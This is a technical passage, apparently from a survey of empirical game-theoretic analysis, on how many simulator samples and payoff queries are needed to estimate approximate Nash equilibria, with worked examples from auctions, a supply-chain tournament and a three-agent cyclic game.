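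The union bound doesn't require the errors in different payoffs to be independent. Tuyls and colleagues assumed independence and used a slightly sharper correction, named after Šidák, which would reduce the number of samples from 958 to 955. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues considered this assumption unnecessarily strong. In their example, every player's payoff is high on snowy days and low on rainy days, so the errors rise and fall together. The union bound still holds as long as the analyst samples the weather independently each time.

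The figure of 958 matches per pairing is cautious. After that many matches, the standard deviation of an even pairing's observed win rate is about 0.016, so an error of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations. The probability that any of the three estimates is off by that much is about 0.6%, well below the permitted 5%. A normal approximation suggests that about 575 matches per pairing would be enough.

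Areyan Viqueria and colleagues measured the slack on 200 random three-player games and 200 congestion games by checking how often the estimated game's approximate equilibria included all the true pure equilibria and nothing with too much regret. The success rate was above 1 − δ, as the theory requires. They then repeated the test with the calculated error multiplied by factors from 0.875 down to 0.5. The success rate was usually still close to 100%, except when they halved the error and δ was below 0.15. By the formula, reducing the error to 62.5% of its calculated value would take about two and a half times as many samples, so in these games the formula required far more samples than necessary.

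Normal approximations carry no guarantee at any finite sample size. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, warn that estimating many payoffs amplifies approximation errors, and that a single mistake can lead to many others about the equilibria. The danger is greatest when a payoff is usually moderate but occasionally extreme, because a small sample may contain none of the extreme values. For win rates, the analyst can avoid the problem by calculating exact binomial probabilities.

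### Using the variance

Most payoffs are less noisy than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Bennett's inequality uses the variance as well as the range. If v is the largest variance of any payoff in the table and L = ln(2K/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every error is at most

cL/(3m) + √(2vL/m).

The first term depends on the range and falls as 1/m. The second depends on the variance and falls more slowly, as 1/√m, so with enough samples it is the one that matters. It follows that

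m ≥ 2 ln(2K/δ) · (c/(3ε) + v/ε²)

samples of each payoff are enough. When the variance is as large as possible, c²/4, the second part of this formula equals the whole of Hoeffding's, and the first part is an extra cost.

That is nearly the situation in the three-agent game. A match between close rivals has a variance of almost 0.25, so at ε = 0.05 Bennett's inequality requires about 1,022 matches per pairing instead of 958. If 92% of matches are drawn, a draw counts as half a win, and each side wins half of the rest, the variance falls to 0.02 and the requirement to 141 matches. Lopsided pairings also require fewer matches, since an agent that wins 98% of the time has a variance of about 0.02. Even with no noise, the formula would require 64 matches, because the analyst could not otherwise rule out a rare extreme result.

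The analyst seldom knows the variance, but can estimate it from the same samples. Cousins and colleagues proved a version of the bound for this case. It protects against three failures for each payoff (an average that is too high, an average that is too low, and a variance that looks too small), so the logarithm becomes L′ = ln(3K/δ). Provided that δ/K is at most 0.03, the error in a payoff with sample variance v̂ is at most

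2cL′/(m − 1) + √(2v̂L′/m).

For the mostly drawn matches, this simplified formula requires 388 matches per pairing, and the full theorem requires 312. The latter is more than twice the 141 needed with a known variance, but about a third of Hoeffding's 958. An analyst can also calculate both bounds and use the smaller. If the matches turn out to be as noisy as possible, this only raises Hoeffding's figure from 958 to 1,039, because the logarithm is larger.

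Wellman and colleagues compared the bounds on four auctions, each with three bidders, one good and six bidding strategies. The auctions differed in how they drew the bidders' valuations, and so in how noisy the payoffs were. In the auction with the lowest variance, Bennett's inequality required far fewer samples than Hoeffding's for the same accuracy. In the auction with the highest variance, Bennett's required more, but only by a small constant factor.

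Areyan Viqueira and colleagues ran a broader test in 2020, generating 60 games from each of ten classes. They scaled the payoffs to lie between −10 and 10, added random noise, and sampled every game at ten sample sizes from 10 to 5,120. Their version of the bound estimates only the largest variance in the table and gives every payoff an interval of the same width. This version gave a smaller guaranteed error than Hoeffding's inequality in every class. The error fell in proportion to 1/m at first and to 1/√m later, as the two terms of the formula predict.

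One test game had two players with 30 strategies each, and so 1,800 payoffs, with noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.125 takes about 157,800 samples per profile by Hoeffding's inequality, and about 1,370 by Bennett's if the variance is known.

These conditions suited the new bound very well because, even in the noisiest setting, the variance was only 1.3% of the maximum possible for payoffs with that range. For a match between equals scored 1 or 0, it is 100% of the maximum. Bennett's inequality will greatly reduce the number of samples an analyst needs in a market simulation where profits could vary enormously but rarely do, although it won't reduce the number needed in a tournament between well-matched programs.

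Variance-sensitive bounds can also be very loose when the sample is small. Wellman and colleagues estimated a two-player auction from 20 samples per profile. The range was 28 and the largest variance was 13.7, so Bennett's inequality bounded the payoff error at about 5.6 and therefore the regret at about 11. The true regret of the equilibrium they found was 0.01. They suggest that they were lucky, but not extraordinarily so.

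### One bound for all the payoffs together

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if no two payoffs ever failed together. This overcounts when a single random condition, such as the weather, moves many payoffs at once. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues avoid the overcounting by using Rademacher averages, which measure how far chance alone could move the most extreme entry in the table.

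The analyst first shifts the payoffs so that they lie between −c/2 and c/2, then draws m random conditions x_1, …, x_m and runs every profile under each of them. For each condition, the analyst also tosses a fair coin to get a sign σ_j of +1 or −1, and calculates

R = max over players i and profiles s of |(1/m) Σ_j σ_j u_i(s; x_j)|.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every payoff error in the table is at most

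2R + 3c √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

Random signs let the analyst use one sample to gauge how much two independent samples of m conditions would typically differ. If two such samples give similar averages for every payoff, both are probably close to the truth. Swapping the jth condition of one sample with the jth condition of the other doesn't change the probabilities, but it reverses the sign of the jth difference between them. The typical gap between the samples is therefore the same as the typical size of a sum with random signs. R measures such a sum for the analyst's one sample, and the factor of 2 accounts for there being two. The last term covers bad luck in the conditions and the coin tosses, and it is small when m is large because changing one condition moves any average by at most c/m.

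The formula does not include the number of payoffs. If a thousand payoffs all rise and fall together, R is about as large as it would be for one of them. The bound can also apply to games with infinitely many strategies, where the union bound is useless.

The constant 3 makes the method impractical for most empirical games. Even if R were zero, the remaining term would be larger than Hoeffding's whole interval unless the table had at least 1/(2δ⁸) payoffs. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues calculate that this is 50 million for δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.05 it is almost 13 billion. In the three-agent game, that term alone would require 5,393 matches per pairing to reach ε = 0.05, compared with 958 for Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

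### Random conditions and simulator runs

When the analyst runs every profile under the same random conditions, samples can be counted in two ways. Cousins and colleagues define data complexity as the number of random conditions the analyst must draw, and query complexity as the number of times the analyst must run the simulator.

In an auction, a random condition might be a set of valuations obtained by surveying real buyers. The survey is expensive, but the analyst can reuse each set of valuations to simulate every combination of bidding strategies. If the simulation takes little compute, data complexity is the measure that matters. In StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, generating a new random seed takes almost no compute but playing the game takes a lot, so query complexity matters instead.

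Reusing conditions makes the payoff estimates for different profiles dependent, but the union bound still holds. Reuse can also make comparisons between strategies more accurate. If snow raises the payoffs of two strategies by the same amount, the number of snowy days in the sample doesn't affect the estimated difference between them. Regret consists of such differences, but a guarantee that bounds each payoff separately doesn't reflect this gain in accuracy.

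The noisiest payoff determines the data complexity, because the analyst needs enough conditions to estimate it. Query complexity depends on the sum of the variances across profiles, because the analyst can run the less noisy profiles under only some of the conditions. Suppose B and C drew most of their matches while the other two pairings stayed nearly even. With known variances and ε = 0.05, the two nearly even pairings would need up to 1,022 matches each, and B against C would need 141. The total would be 2,185 instead of 3,066, but the analyst would need just as many conditions as before.

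A method can need fewer simulator runs than another but more random conditions. Cousins and colleagues tested an algorithm that stops running a profile once its payoffs are estimated accurately enough. They used three-player congestion games with 343 profiles, in which most payoffs were moderately noisy and a few were very noisy. The algorithm needed fewer simulator runs than sampling every profile equally, even when the equal-sampling method was given the largest variance in advance. But it drew considerably more random conditions, more even than Hoeffding's inequality requires. This is because it has to keep drawing until it has estimated the noisiest payoffs accurately enough, and its guarantee must account for every point at which it might have stopped.

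### Stopping when the result looks good

An analyst who has to estimate the variance can't know in advance how many samples will be enough. The natural procedure is to take some samples, calculate the bound, and take more if it is too wide. But every bound described so far assumes that the analyst fixed the sample size beforehand.

Suppose an analyst expects A to be the strongest of the three agents and stops the matches between A and C as soon as A is ahead. With a fixed 100 matches, the probability that A finishes ahead is about 31%. But if the analyst checks after every match and sets no limit on the number of matches, the probability that A is ahead at some point is the ratio of A's win rate to C's, 0.48/0.52, or 92%.

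Confidence intervals have the same problem. Suppose two agents are evenly matched, and an interval computed at a single sample size wrongly excludes a 50% win rate in 5% of experiments. If the analyst checks at ten equally spaced sample sizes, at least one interval will exclude 50% in about 19% of experiments. With unlimited checking, an interval is certain to exclude 50% eventually, because the average of m samples of a noisy payoff keeps deviating from its mean by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√m, however large m becomes (the law of the iterated logarithm).

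The remedy is a time-uniform bound, which holds at every planned check simultaneously. The simplest version applies the union bound over the checks as well as the payoffs, so with T planned checks, K becomes KT in the logarithm. Ten checks on the three-agent game would raise Hoeffding's requirement at ε = 0.05 from 958 matches per pairing to 1,419. The analyst may then stop at any of the ten for any reason, including a good result or running out of budget.

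Each additional check increases the correction, so the analyst should space the checks out. Cousins and colleagues multiply the sample size by a constant factor β between checks. Their schedule starts near the smallest sample at which even a noiseless payoff could pass, and ends where Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that every payoff passes. The number of checks is the base-β logarithm of 3c/(4ε), rounded up. A small β means more checks and a larger correction, but if β is large, an analyst who just misses the target at one check may take almost β times as many samples as necessary by the next.

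The table applies their rule to the three-agent game at ε = 0.05. At each check the analyst uses the smaller of Hoeffding's bound and the bound based on the sample variance. The first row gives the smallest sample size that would have been enough if the analyst had happened to choose it in advance.

| Schedule | Nearly even matches, no draws | Mostly drawn matches |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the right sample size | 1,039 | 312 |
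| 4 checks, doubling each time (β = 2) | 1,404 | 702 |
| 29 checks, growing by 10% (β = 1.1) | 1,811 | 525 |

Checking frequently reduces the number of samples needed when the payoff variance is low, but increases it when the variance is high. With either schedule, sampling for the matches that mostly end in draws stops well before the 958 samples required by Hoeffding's bound, even though the analyst did not know the variance at the start.

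Checking increases the required sample size, but the increase grows very slowly as the target becomes stricter. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of c/ε and affects the sample size only through another logarithm, so the increase is of order log log(c/ε). Cousins and colleagues proved that, apart from this increase and some constant factors, their method matches the sample size that Bennett's inequality would require if the variances were known.

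For analysts who do not want to commit to a final sample size, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues suggest doubling the sample at each check and dividing δ among infinitely many checks in a geometrically decreasing sequence. If the first check may fail with probability δ/2, the second with δ/4 and so on, the total is still δ. At check t this adds about 0.7t to the logarithm. Allowing check t to fail with probability 6δ/(π²t²) also gives a total of δ, but adds only about 2 ln t + 0.5, which is less from the sixth check onwards. Because the sample size m doubles each time, t grows like ln m and the added term grows like ln ln m. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that this term cannot grow more slowly in any bound that holds at every sample size.

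If the analyst adds strategies after seeing the first results, the new payoffs also need a share of δ, so it is wise to reserve some of it at the start.

### Making each sample less noisy

An analyst can sometimes remove part of the noise from existing samples instead of taking more. Wellman and colleagues describe control variates, which correct a payoff for luck that the analyst can observe. In an auction, for example, a player who draws high valuations will earn more than usual with any sensible strategy. If the analyst knows the average valuation across all possible draws, they can adjust that player's payoff downwards.

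Let Y be the payoff in one run and D an observable quantity, such as the player's valuation, whose true mean μ is known. Write Ȳ and D̄ for their averages over the sample. The adjusted estimate is

Ȳ − b(D̄ − μ).

For any fixed b, the expected value of the estimate is the true payoff, because D̄ − μ is zero on average. The b that minimizes the variance of the estimate is the covariance of Y and D divided by the variance of D, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to payoff against D. Using this b multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and D. A correlation of about 0.71 therefore halves the variance.

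An early application was a supply-chain game in the Trading Agent Competition, in which six programs ran competing computer manufacturers for a simulated year, buying parts, assembling machines and selling them to customers whose demand varied randomly. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues studied whether ordering huge quantities of parts on the first day was profitable. Each game took about an hour, so they could run only about 30 for most combinations of strategies. Profits depended heavily on demand, so a strategy could look good just because its games had more customers.

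The competition's rules specified how demand evolved, and simulating demand alone was very fast. Estelle and colleagues generated 200,000 demand histories, which would have taken 22.8 years to produce by playing full games. Demand averaged 196 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 77. The researchers then fitted a straight line to profit against demand and averaged its predictions over the simulated demand distribution. Because the fit is linear, this is equivalent to the formula above.

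They first applied the adjustment to the tournament itself. In some games, their own program, Deep Maize, had placed enormous first-day orders to block everyone else's. Programs averaged a profit of $3.97 million in those games and a loss of $4.02 million in the others. After the adjustment, the averages were a profit of $5.20 million and a loss of $1.41 million. The blocking strategy still appeared to help the whole field, but differences in demand accounted for about a sixth of the original gap.

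According to Wellman and colleagues, each sample of this game took seven CPU-hours, and adjusting for demand reduced the simulation needed by up to 50%. They add that similar corrections were essential in poker for comparing programs of nearly equal strength.

The saving depends on finding an observable quantity that explains much of the variation in the payoff. In a board game, the obvious candidate is who moves first. If the first player wins 60% of the matches between two equal agents, correcting for an uneven split of first moves removes only 4% of the variance. The analyst could get the same benefit by alternating the first move.

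Control variates also complicate the guarantees. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the payoffs, and subtracting a multiple of D can widen that range, so the required number of samples may rise even though the estimate has improved. Only a bound that depends on the variance can take advantage of the lower variance. Estimating the slope from the same samples also makes the adjusted payoffs dependent on one another and may slightly bias their average. Estelle and colleagues accepted some bias from assuming a straight line, judging that the lower variance made up for it in small samples. An analyst who needs a strict guarantee can estimate the slope from a separate batch of runs and apply Bennett's inequality to the rest.

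## Choosing which payoffs to query when there is no noise

Tighter bounds and variance reduction lower the number of runs each payoff needs, but the total number of runs also depends on how many payoffs the analyst estimates. In the exact-query model, one query reveals a profile's true payoffs, so the analyst can reduce the number of queries only by leaving some profiles unqueried. How many can be skipped depends on what the analyst wants to learn about the game.

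### Confirming an answer

Computing the regret of a given pure profile requires the payoffs of that profile and of every profile that one player could reach by switching alone, which is 1 + Σ_i (|S_i| − 1) profiles. *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Cassell, 2014) gives the example of a market with 100 participants who each have three strategies. The game has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pure profiles, but 201 queries are enough to confirm or reject any one of them as an equilibrium. If the participants are interchangeable, there are 5,151 distinct profiles, and checking the one where everybody uses the first strategy takes three queries.

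A mixed profile takes more. In a two-player table with n rows and k columns, suppose the row player mixes over s rows and the column player over t columns. To find the row player's best alternative, the analyst needs all n rows in the t columns that the opponent uses, which is nt cells. The column player's alternatives take another ks cells. The two sets share the st cells where both players use their own strategies, so the confirmation set has

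nt + ks − st

cells. Every other cell pairs a row that the row player never uses with a column that the column player never uses, and no single player can reach it by deviating. For a table with 21 strategies per player, the size that Lanier and colleagues used in their tests, the formula gives:

| Strategies in each support | Cells needed | Share of the 441 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 9% |
| 2 | 80 | 18% |
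| 5 | 185 | 42% |
| 12 | 360 | 82% |
| 21 | 441 | 100% |

With more players, the set of pure profiles needed to confirm an equilibrium grows exponentially in the size of the supports. If five players have ten strategies each, confirming an equilibrium in which everyone mixes over two strategies requires 672 of the 100,000 pure profiles, and confirming one in which everyone mixes over five requires 18,750.

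In the three-agent game, two exact queries, A against B and A against C, are enough to show that fielding A has a regret of 0.02. Confirming the true equilibrium also requires querying B against C, because that equilibrium uses all three agents.

An analyst who wants to find every equilibrium of a general game has to fill in the whole payoff table. Cassell notes that any pure profile without payoff estimates might be an equilibrium, because its payoffs might be so high that no player would gain by switching strategies.

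### A rough equilibrium from one row and one column

Usually the analyst has no candidate equilibrium to check and must find one. Fearnley and colleagues adapted an algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou that always finds a 0.5-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The adapted algorithm uses 2|S| − 1 queries when each player has |S| strategies.

1. Pick any row r and query all |S| cells in it.
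2. Find the column c that pays the column player most in row r, and query the other |S| − 1 cells of that column.
3. Find the row b that pays the row player most in column c.
4. Return the profile in which the column player always plays c and the row player plays r and b with probability 0.5 each.

The row player's regret is at most 0.5, because b is a best response to c and playing r, which happens half the time, loses at most 1. The column player's regret is also at most 0.5, because no column gives a higher payoff than c against r, and another column might give up to 1 more than c against b, which the row player plays only half the time.

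On Kiekintveld's table, the algorithm queries four of the six cells. Starting from row D, it finds that M is the column player's best response and that U is the row player's best response to M. It returns a profile in which the row player mixes D and U equally and the column player plays M. This profile has a regret of 0.5, on payoffs that range from 2 to 11. Starting from row U, the algorithm finds that R is the column player's best response. U is already the best response to R, so the algorithm returns the exact equilibrium.

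These queries also reveal the exact amount g that the row player would gain by switching from r to b. If the row player plays b with probability g/(1 + g) instead of 0.5, then by the same argument neither player's regret exceeds g/(1 + g). This bound is below 0.5 unless g = 1, its largest possible value.

The number of queries can't be much lower. Suppose an analyst makes fewer than |S| − 1 queries and they all return 0 for both players. At least two columns have no queries. Either of them might give the column player 1 in every row, so guaranteeing regret of at most 0.5 requires the column player to play each with probability exactly 0.5. Some row has probability at most 1/|S|, and that row might give the row player 1 in both of those columns while every other row gives 0. The row player's regret would then be at least 1 − 1/|S|, which is above 0.5 when |S| is at least 3.

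Allowing more regret reduces the number of queries only slightly at first. Fearnley and colleagues show that 2|S| − i + 1 queries are enough for a regret of 1 − 1/i. With 21 strategies per player, that is 41 queries for a regret of 0.5, 39 for 0.75 and 23 for 0.95. A regret of 0.952 requires no queries, because players who choose uniformly at random play a best response with probability at least 1/21.

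A regret of half the payoff range is also too large for many purposes. No profile of the three-agent game has a regret above 0.15, so the guarantee rules out none of them.

### What more queries buy

Fearnley and Savani later found a randomized algorithm that lowers the guaranteed regret to about 0.382 + ε, using on the order of |S| log |S| / ε² queries. Fearnley and colleagues proved that reaching a regret of order 1/log |S| takes at least on the order of |S| log |S| queries. They also showed that 2|S| − 1 queries are not enough for every regret below 0.5, although the example in their proof has more than 2²⁵⁶ strategies per player. These are lower bounds, so a small regret could require far more queries.

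Finding an exact equilibrium can require querying every payoff in the table, even in a zero-sum game. The proof uses a game in which each player picks one of |S| options. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. After a tiny change to every payoff, the equilibrium is still unique and still uses every strategy, but its exact weights depend on all the changes, so an analyst who has skipped a cell can't compute them. The three-agent game has the same property, since its equilibrium weights depend on all three winning margins. Fearnley and Savani extended the result to randomized algorithms, which need a number of queries proportional to |S|² in the worst case.

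Babichenko proved that finding a well-supported approximate equilibrium can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of players, even when each has only two strategies. In such an equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses is close to a best response.

These worst cases apply when the analyst knows only the size of the game and the range of its payoffs. Fearnley and colleagues also studied games with a known structure. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of at most d neighbours. The analyst can learn the whole game by querying only the profiles in which at most d + 1 players depart from their first strategy. These queries reveal each player's neighbours, since only a neighbour's switch can change that player's payoff, and they also supply the payoffs. For 20 players with two strategies and at most two neighbours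 each, the analyst needs to query 1,351 of the 1,048,576 profiles.

Other games can be solved without learning all the payoffs. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and a road's travel time never falls as more drivers use it. The analyst can find an equilibrium by binary search on the number of drivers using the first road, which takes about ten queries for 1,000 drivers.

### Zero-sum games with few useful strategies

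In a zero-sum game, a payoff that is good for one player is bad for the other, so an unqueried cell can't be good for both. This makes it possible to find every equilibrium without querying every cell. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) showed how the number of queries needed depends on the number of strategies that equilibria use.

Count the rows that appear in at least one equilibrium, do the same for the columns, and let w be the larger number. With probability at least 1 − δ, their randomized algorithm finds all the equilibria from a number of cells of order

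|S| w⁵ log |S| log(|S|/δ).

If w stays fixed, this grows only slightly faster than |S|, while the table grows as |S|². This is because, as with the confirmation set, a cell outside both the useful rows and the useful columns has no effect on the equilibria. At most 2|S|w − w² cells matter, but the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones.

Take the simplest case, a strict saddle point. This is a cell whose payoff to the row player is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, with no ties. The algorithm finds it by elimination:

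1. Choose a few rows at random and query them completely.
2. Note the highest of these entries in each column, and pick the column where it is lowest.
3. Query the rest of that column and discard the half of the rows with the lowest entries in it.
4. Do the same for the columns with the roles exchanged, and repeat until one cell is left.

Step 3 almost never discards the saddle point's row. No entry in the saddle point's column is above the saddle value, so the lowest of the column maxima in step 2 can't be above it either. The random rows almost certainly include one from the upper half of the chosen column, in which case the entries in the lower half are all at or below the saddle value. The saddle value is the lowest entry in its row, so that row's entry in any other column is above it. In the saddle point's own column, the row has the highest entry.

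For mixed equilibria, Maiti and colleagues apply this search to a much larger imaginary table. Each row represents a set of rows from the original game, each column represents a set of columns, and each entry is the equilibrium payoff when the players may use only those sets. After a small adjustment to break ties, the useful strategies form a strict saddle point of the larger table. Reading one row of this table requires at most |S|w cells of the original. The search requires reading on the order of w² log |S| log(|S|/δ) rows and columns. Because the analyst doesn't know how many strategies are useful, the search is repeated for every combination of sizes, which multiplies the number of cells read by another w².

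Earlier results covered the extremes. Bienstock and co-authors had found a strict saddle point with a number of queries proportional to |S|, and Fearnley and Savani had proved a lower bound for equilibria that use every strategy. Auger and co-authors had treated the cases in between, but only for tables of 0s and 1s with a single equilibrium, and with a factor of w⁴ʷ. For w = 5, that factor is about 95 trillion, compared with 3,125 for w⁵.

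Maiti and colleagues also proved that some games require at least (|S| − 1)(w + 1)/2 queries on average. In their example, every row but one has a single 0 at a random position among w cells, and missing any of these zeros would give the wrong set of equilibria. Finding each zero takes (w + 1)/2 queries on average. With 1,000 strategies and w = 10, that is about 5,500 queries in a game with a million cells.

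The gap between w and w⁵ matters a lot in practice. If the constant hidden in the upper bound is 1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs fewer queries than filling the whole table only above about 7,000 strategies per player for w = 2, and about 1.6 million for w = 5. It also takes more than polynomial time to run. The result shows that useful savings may exist for the tables most analysts build, but the algorithm is not yet a practical way to get them.

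### Searching for the lowest regret

Practical methods give up worst-case guarantees and use the payoffs found so far to choose the next query. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, tested one such method, minimum-regret-first search, which looks for pure profiles and works for any number of players.

1. Query a random profile.
2. For each queried profile, record the largest gain from any deviation queried so far, or zero if none pays. This is a lower bound on the profile's regret.
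3. Take the unconfirmed profile with the lowest bound. If all its deviations have known payoffs, the bound is its exact regret, and the profile is confirmed. Otherwise, query one of the missing deviations.
4. Update the bounds for the new profile and its neighbours, and go back to step 3.

When several deviations have not yet been queried, the search queries the one most likely to raise the deviating player's payoff. For each player and strategy, it counts how often switching to that strategy has raised the player's payoff so far, and it picks the deviation with the highest count.

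Suppose the search starts at (D, M) in Kiekintveld's table. The column player would lose by moving to L or R, so the bound stays at zero until the search queries (U, M) and finds that the row player gains 1 by moving to U. After four queries, the search has confirmed that (D, M) has a regret of 1. It moves on to (U, M), whose bound is still zero, and queries the two missing deviations, (U, L) and (U, R). It has now queried all six cells, which also confirms that (U, R) is an exact equilibrium. The analyst could have stopped after four queries if a regret of 1 was acceptable.

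Jordan and colleagues compared the method with the tabu search of Sureka and Wurman, in which players take turns switching to their best responses and a list of past profiles keeps the search from cycling. They generated 20 games of each type and ran each method 100 times per game from random starting points. The table gives the average share of profiles that each method queried before confirming a pure equilibrium. For the random games, the average covers only the 12 games of each size that had a pure equilibrium.

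| Game | Profiles | Confirmation set | Minimum-regret-first | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs, 5 players, 5 strategies | 3,125 | 21 (0.7%) | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| Random payoffs, 5 players, 10 strategies | 100,000 | 46 (0.05%) | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Congestion, 4 players, 16 strategies | 65,536 | 61 (0.09%) | 0.15% | 0.10% |

In the random games, nearly all the queries went into finding the equilibrium, since confirming it requires querying less than 1% of the table. Each payoff was drawn independently, so one profile's payoffs did not help predict its neighbours'. The searches still did much better than querying profiles in random order, which in the smaller games would cover about 95% of the table, on average, before completing the confirmation set of a given equilibrium.

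Congestion games are far easier because a series of best responses always leads to an equilibrium. Tabu search needed about 66 queries, barely more than the 61 needed just to confirm an equilibrium. Most games that analysts simulate probably lie between these two types, so neither result is a good predictor of the savings in a new application.

The two methods differed more in what they found during the search. In the random games, minimum-regret-first search confirmed profiles with low regret much earlier than tabu search did. It also confirms every profile eventually, whereas tabu search rarely confirmed an equilibrium in three of the smaller games. Analysts who may run out of budget, or whose game may have no pure equilibrium, therefore have good reason to prefer minimum-regret-first search. Jordan and colleagues also developed an algorithm for noisy queries that divides samples among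 profiles.

### Building up from smaller games

The only equilibrium of the three-agent game is mixed, so minimum-regret-first search would end with both players fielding A, at a regret of 0.02. Wellman and colleagues describe a search that finds mixed equilibria by working through subgames, in which the players may use only some of the strategies. A subgame is complete when the analyst has queried all its profiles. For games with interchangeable players, the search goes as follows.

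1. Solve every complete subgame that would become incomplete if it included another strategy. Each solution is a candidate for an equilibrium of the full game.
2. Check each candidate against the strategies outside its support, and query any deviations that are missing. If a deviation gains more than the permitted regret, it refutes the candidate. If none does, the candidate is confirmed.
3. Stop if at least one candidate is confirmed and none is still waiting for a check.
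4. If every candidate has failed, take the support of a refuted one, add the strategy that did best against it, and complete that subgame. Then return to step 1.

An equilibrium of the full game is also an equilibrium of every subgame that contains its support, because removing strategies only removes possible deviations. So looking at subgames doesn't by itself make the search miss an equilibrium, though the solver still has to find it in one of those subgames.

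The auction with bidding fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 shows how this saves queries, if its estimated payoffs are treated as exact. The analyst starts with the subgame that contains only 0.5, where each player earns 36.8. A lone player who switched to 0.7 would earn 25.6, but one who switched to 0.3 would earn 36.9, so this candidate equilibrium fails by a margin of 0.1. The analyst adds 0.3 and completes the subgame of 0.3 and 0.5 with two more queries. In its only equilibrium, everybody bids 0.3 and earns 51.5. A final query shows that a lone player who switched to 0.7 would earn only 28.9, which confirms the equilibrium after querying six of the ten profiles.

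If the analyst had allowed a regret of 0.2, the search would have stopped after three queries and returned the profile in which everybody bids 0.5. That answer would have met the regret target but understated the players' earnings at the exact equilibrium by almost 30%.

Step 4 can fail. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with three interchangeable players and three strategies in which the analyst has queried nine of the ten profiles, yet every complete subgame gives a misleading answer. Agents A, B and C provide an example if three players each choose one of them, each player's agent plays the other two players' agents, and a player's payoff is their agent's average probability of winning.

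| Strategies allowed | Equilibrium of the subgame | Best response from all three |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | everybody fields A | C, which earns 0.52 instead of 0.50 |
| A and C | everybody fields C | B, which earns 0.55 instead of 0.50 |
| B and C | everybody fields B | A, which earns 0.60 instead of 0.50 |

Adding C to the support of the first solution gives the subgame of A and C, which the analyst has already solved. Adding B to the support of the next solution gives B and C, and adding A to the last gives A and B again, so the search cycles. The true equilibrium mixes all three agents. An analyst who didn't know how the payoffs were constructed couldn't calculate it without the one missing profile, in which each player uses a different agent.

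The remedy is to extend one of the complete subgames anyway, even though no result supports this choice. In the worst case, the search fills the whole table, which always contains an equilibrium. This problem can't arise with two players, because every profile contains at most two strategies, so completing all the pairs completes the game.

Analysts who predict missing payoffs with a model can use the same confirmation step to decide which predictions to replace with real queries.

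### Queries that return a whole vector

Recent theoretical work on zero-sum games studies a much more informative query, in which the algorithm names a mixed strategy for each player and learns the expected payoff of every pure strategy against the opponent's mixture. For about twenty years, the best methods needed on the order of 1/ε queries to reach regret ε, apart from logarithmic factors. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) reduced this to ε^(−8/9). Tsuchiya (2026) reports in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that the best upper bound is now ε^(−2/3) and that, for large tables, deterministic algorithms can't do better apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, these rates correspond to about 100, 60 and 22 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

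An analyst who can query only single cells can't achieve these numbers. Reproducing one vector query against mixtures with supports of s and t strategies takes nt + ks − st cells, which are exactly the confirmation set of that pair of mixtures. If both mixtures use every strategy, that is the whole table. Even for an approximate answer, an analyst who queries single cells has to visit nearly every row, since any row left out might be the best one, whereas a single vector query includes information about every row.

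Lower bounds do carry over from vector queries to single-cell queries, because an algorithm could use a vector query to look up a single cell, but they are too weak to be useful. Tsuchiya proved that, for a fixed small regret, the number of vector queries a deterministic algorithm needs grows at least with the logarithm of the number of strategies. The number of single-cell queries has to grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

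## Moving samples to the payoffs that matter

When queries are noisy, the analyst also chooses how many times to run each profile, and can revise that choice as results arrive. Suppose an analyst of the three-agent game only wants to know who beats whom, which settles whether the cycle exists. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 240 matches for A against B, 958 for B against C and 5,985 for C against A are enough to keep the total probability of error to at most 5%. That is 7,183 matches in all, compared with 17,955 if every pairing is run 5,985 times.

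These figures apply only if the analyst knows the winning margins in advance. Otherwise, the analyst has to keep playing each pairing until the confidence interval around the observed win rate excludes 50%, and the intervals must be wide enough to allow for repeated checking. The last column of the table gives the approximate average number of matches when the analyst checks after 250 matches and then after each doubling, up to 32,000.

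| Pairing | Winning margin | Matches if the margin is known | Average matches with eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.10 | 240 | 540 |
| B beats C | 0.05 | 958 | 2,100 |
| C beats A | 0.02 | 5,985 | 13,000 |
| Total | | 7,183 | 15,600 |
| Total if all pairings continue until the last is settled | | 17,955 | 39,000 |

Not knowing the margins roughly doubles the number of matches. Stopping each pairing separately still saves 60% of them.

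### Sampling in rounds

The general form of this procedure is progressive sampling with pruning. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues introduced it in 2019 by adding pruning to an existing data-mining method that samples in growing batches.

1. Choose a schedule of T increasing sample sizes, and mark every payoff as active.
2. Run each profile that has an active payoff until it reaches the next sample size in the schedule.
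3. Calculate an error bound for each active payoff, with KT in place of K in the logarithm so that all the bounds hold at every check.
4. Apply a test to each active payoff. If the payoff passes, freeze its estimate and stop sampling it.
5. Stop when no payoff is active or the schedule runs out.

A schedule that is too short can end before the estimates reach the target accuracy. Cousins and colleagues use a schedule long enough to rule this out.

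The test in step 4, which stops sampling when the interval excludes 50%, identifies the winner of each pairing. But the analyst will typically stop the matches between A and B while A's win rate is still uncertain by about eight percentage points. The estimated equilibrium weights could then be very inaccurate, because they depend on the size of every margin.

### Freezing payoffs that are accurate enough

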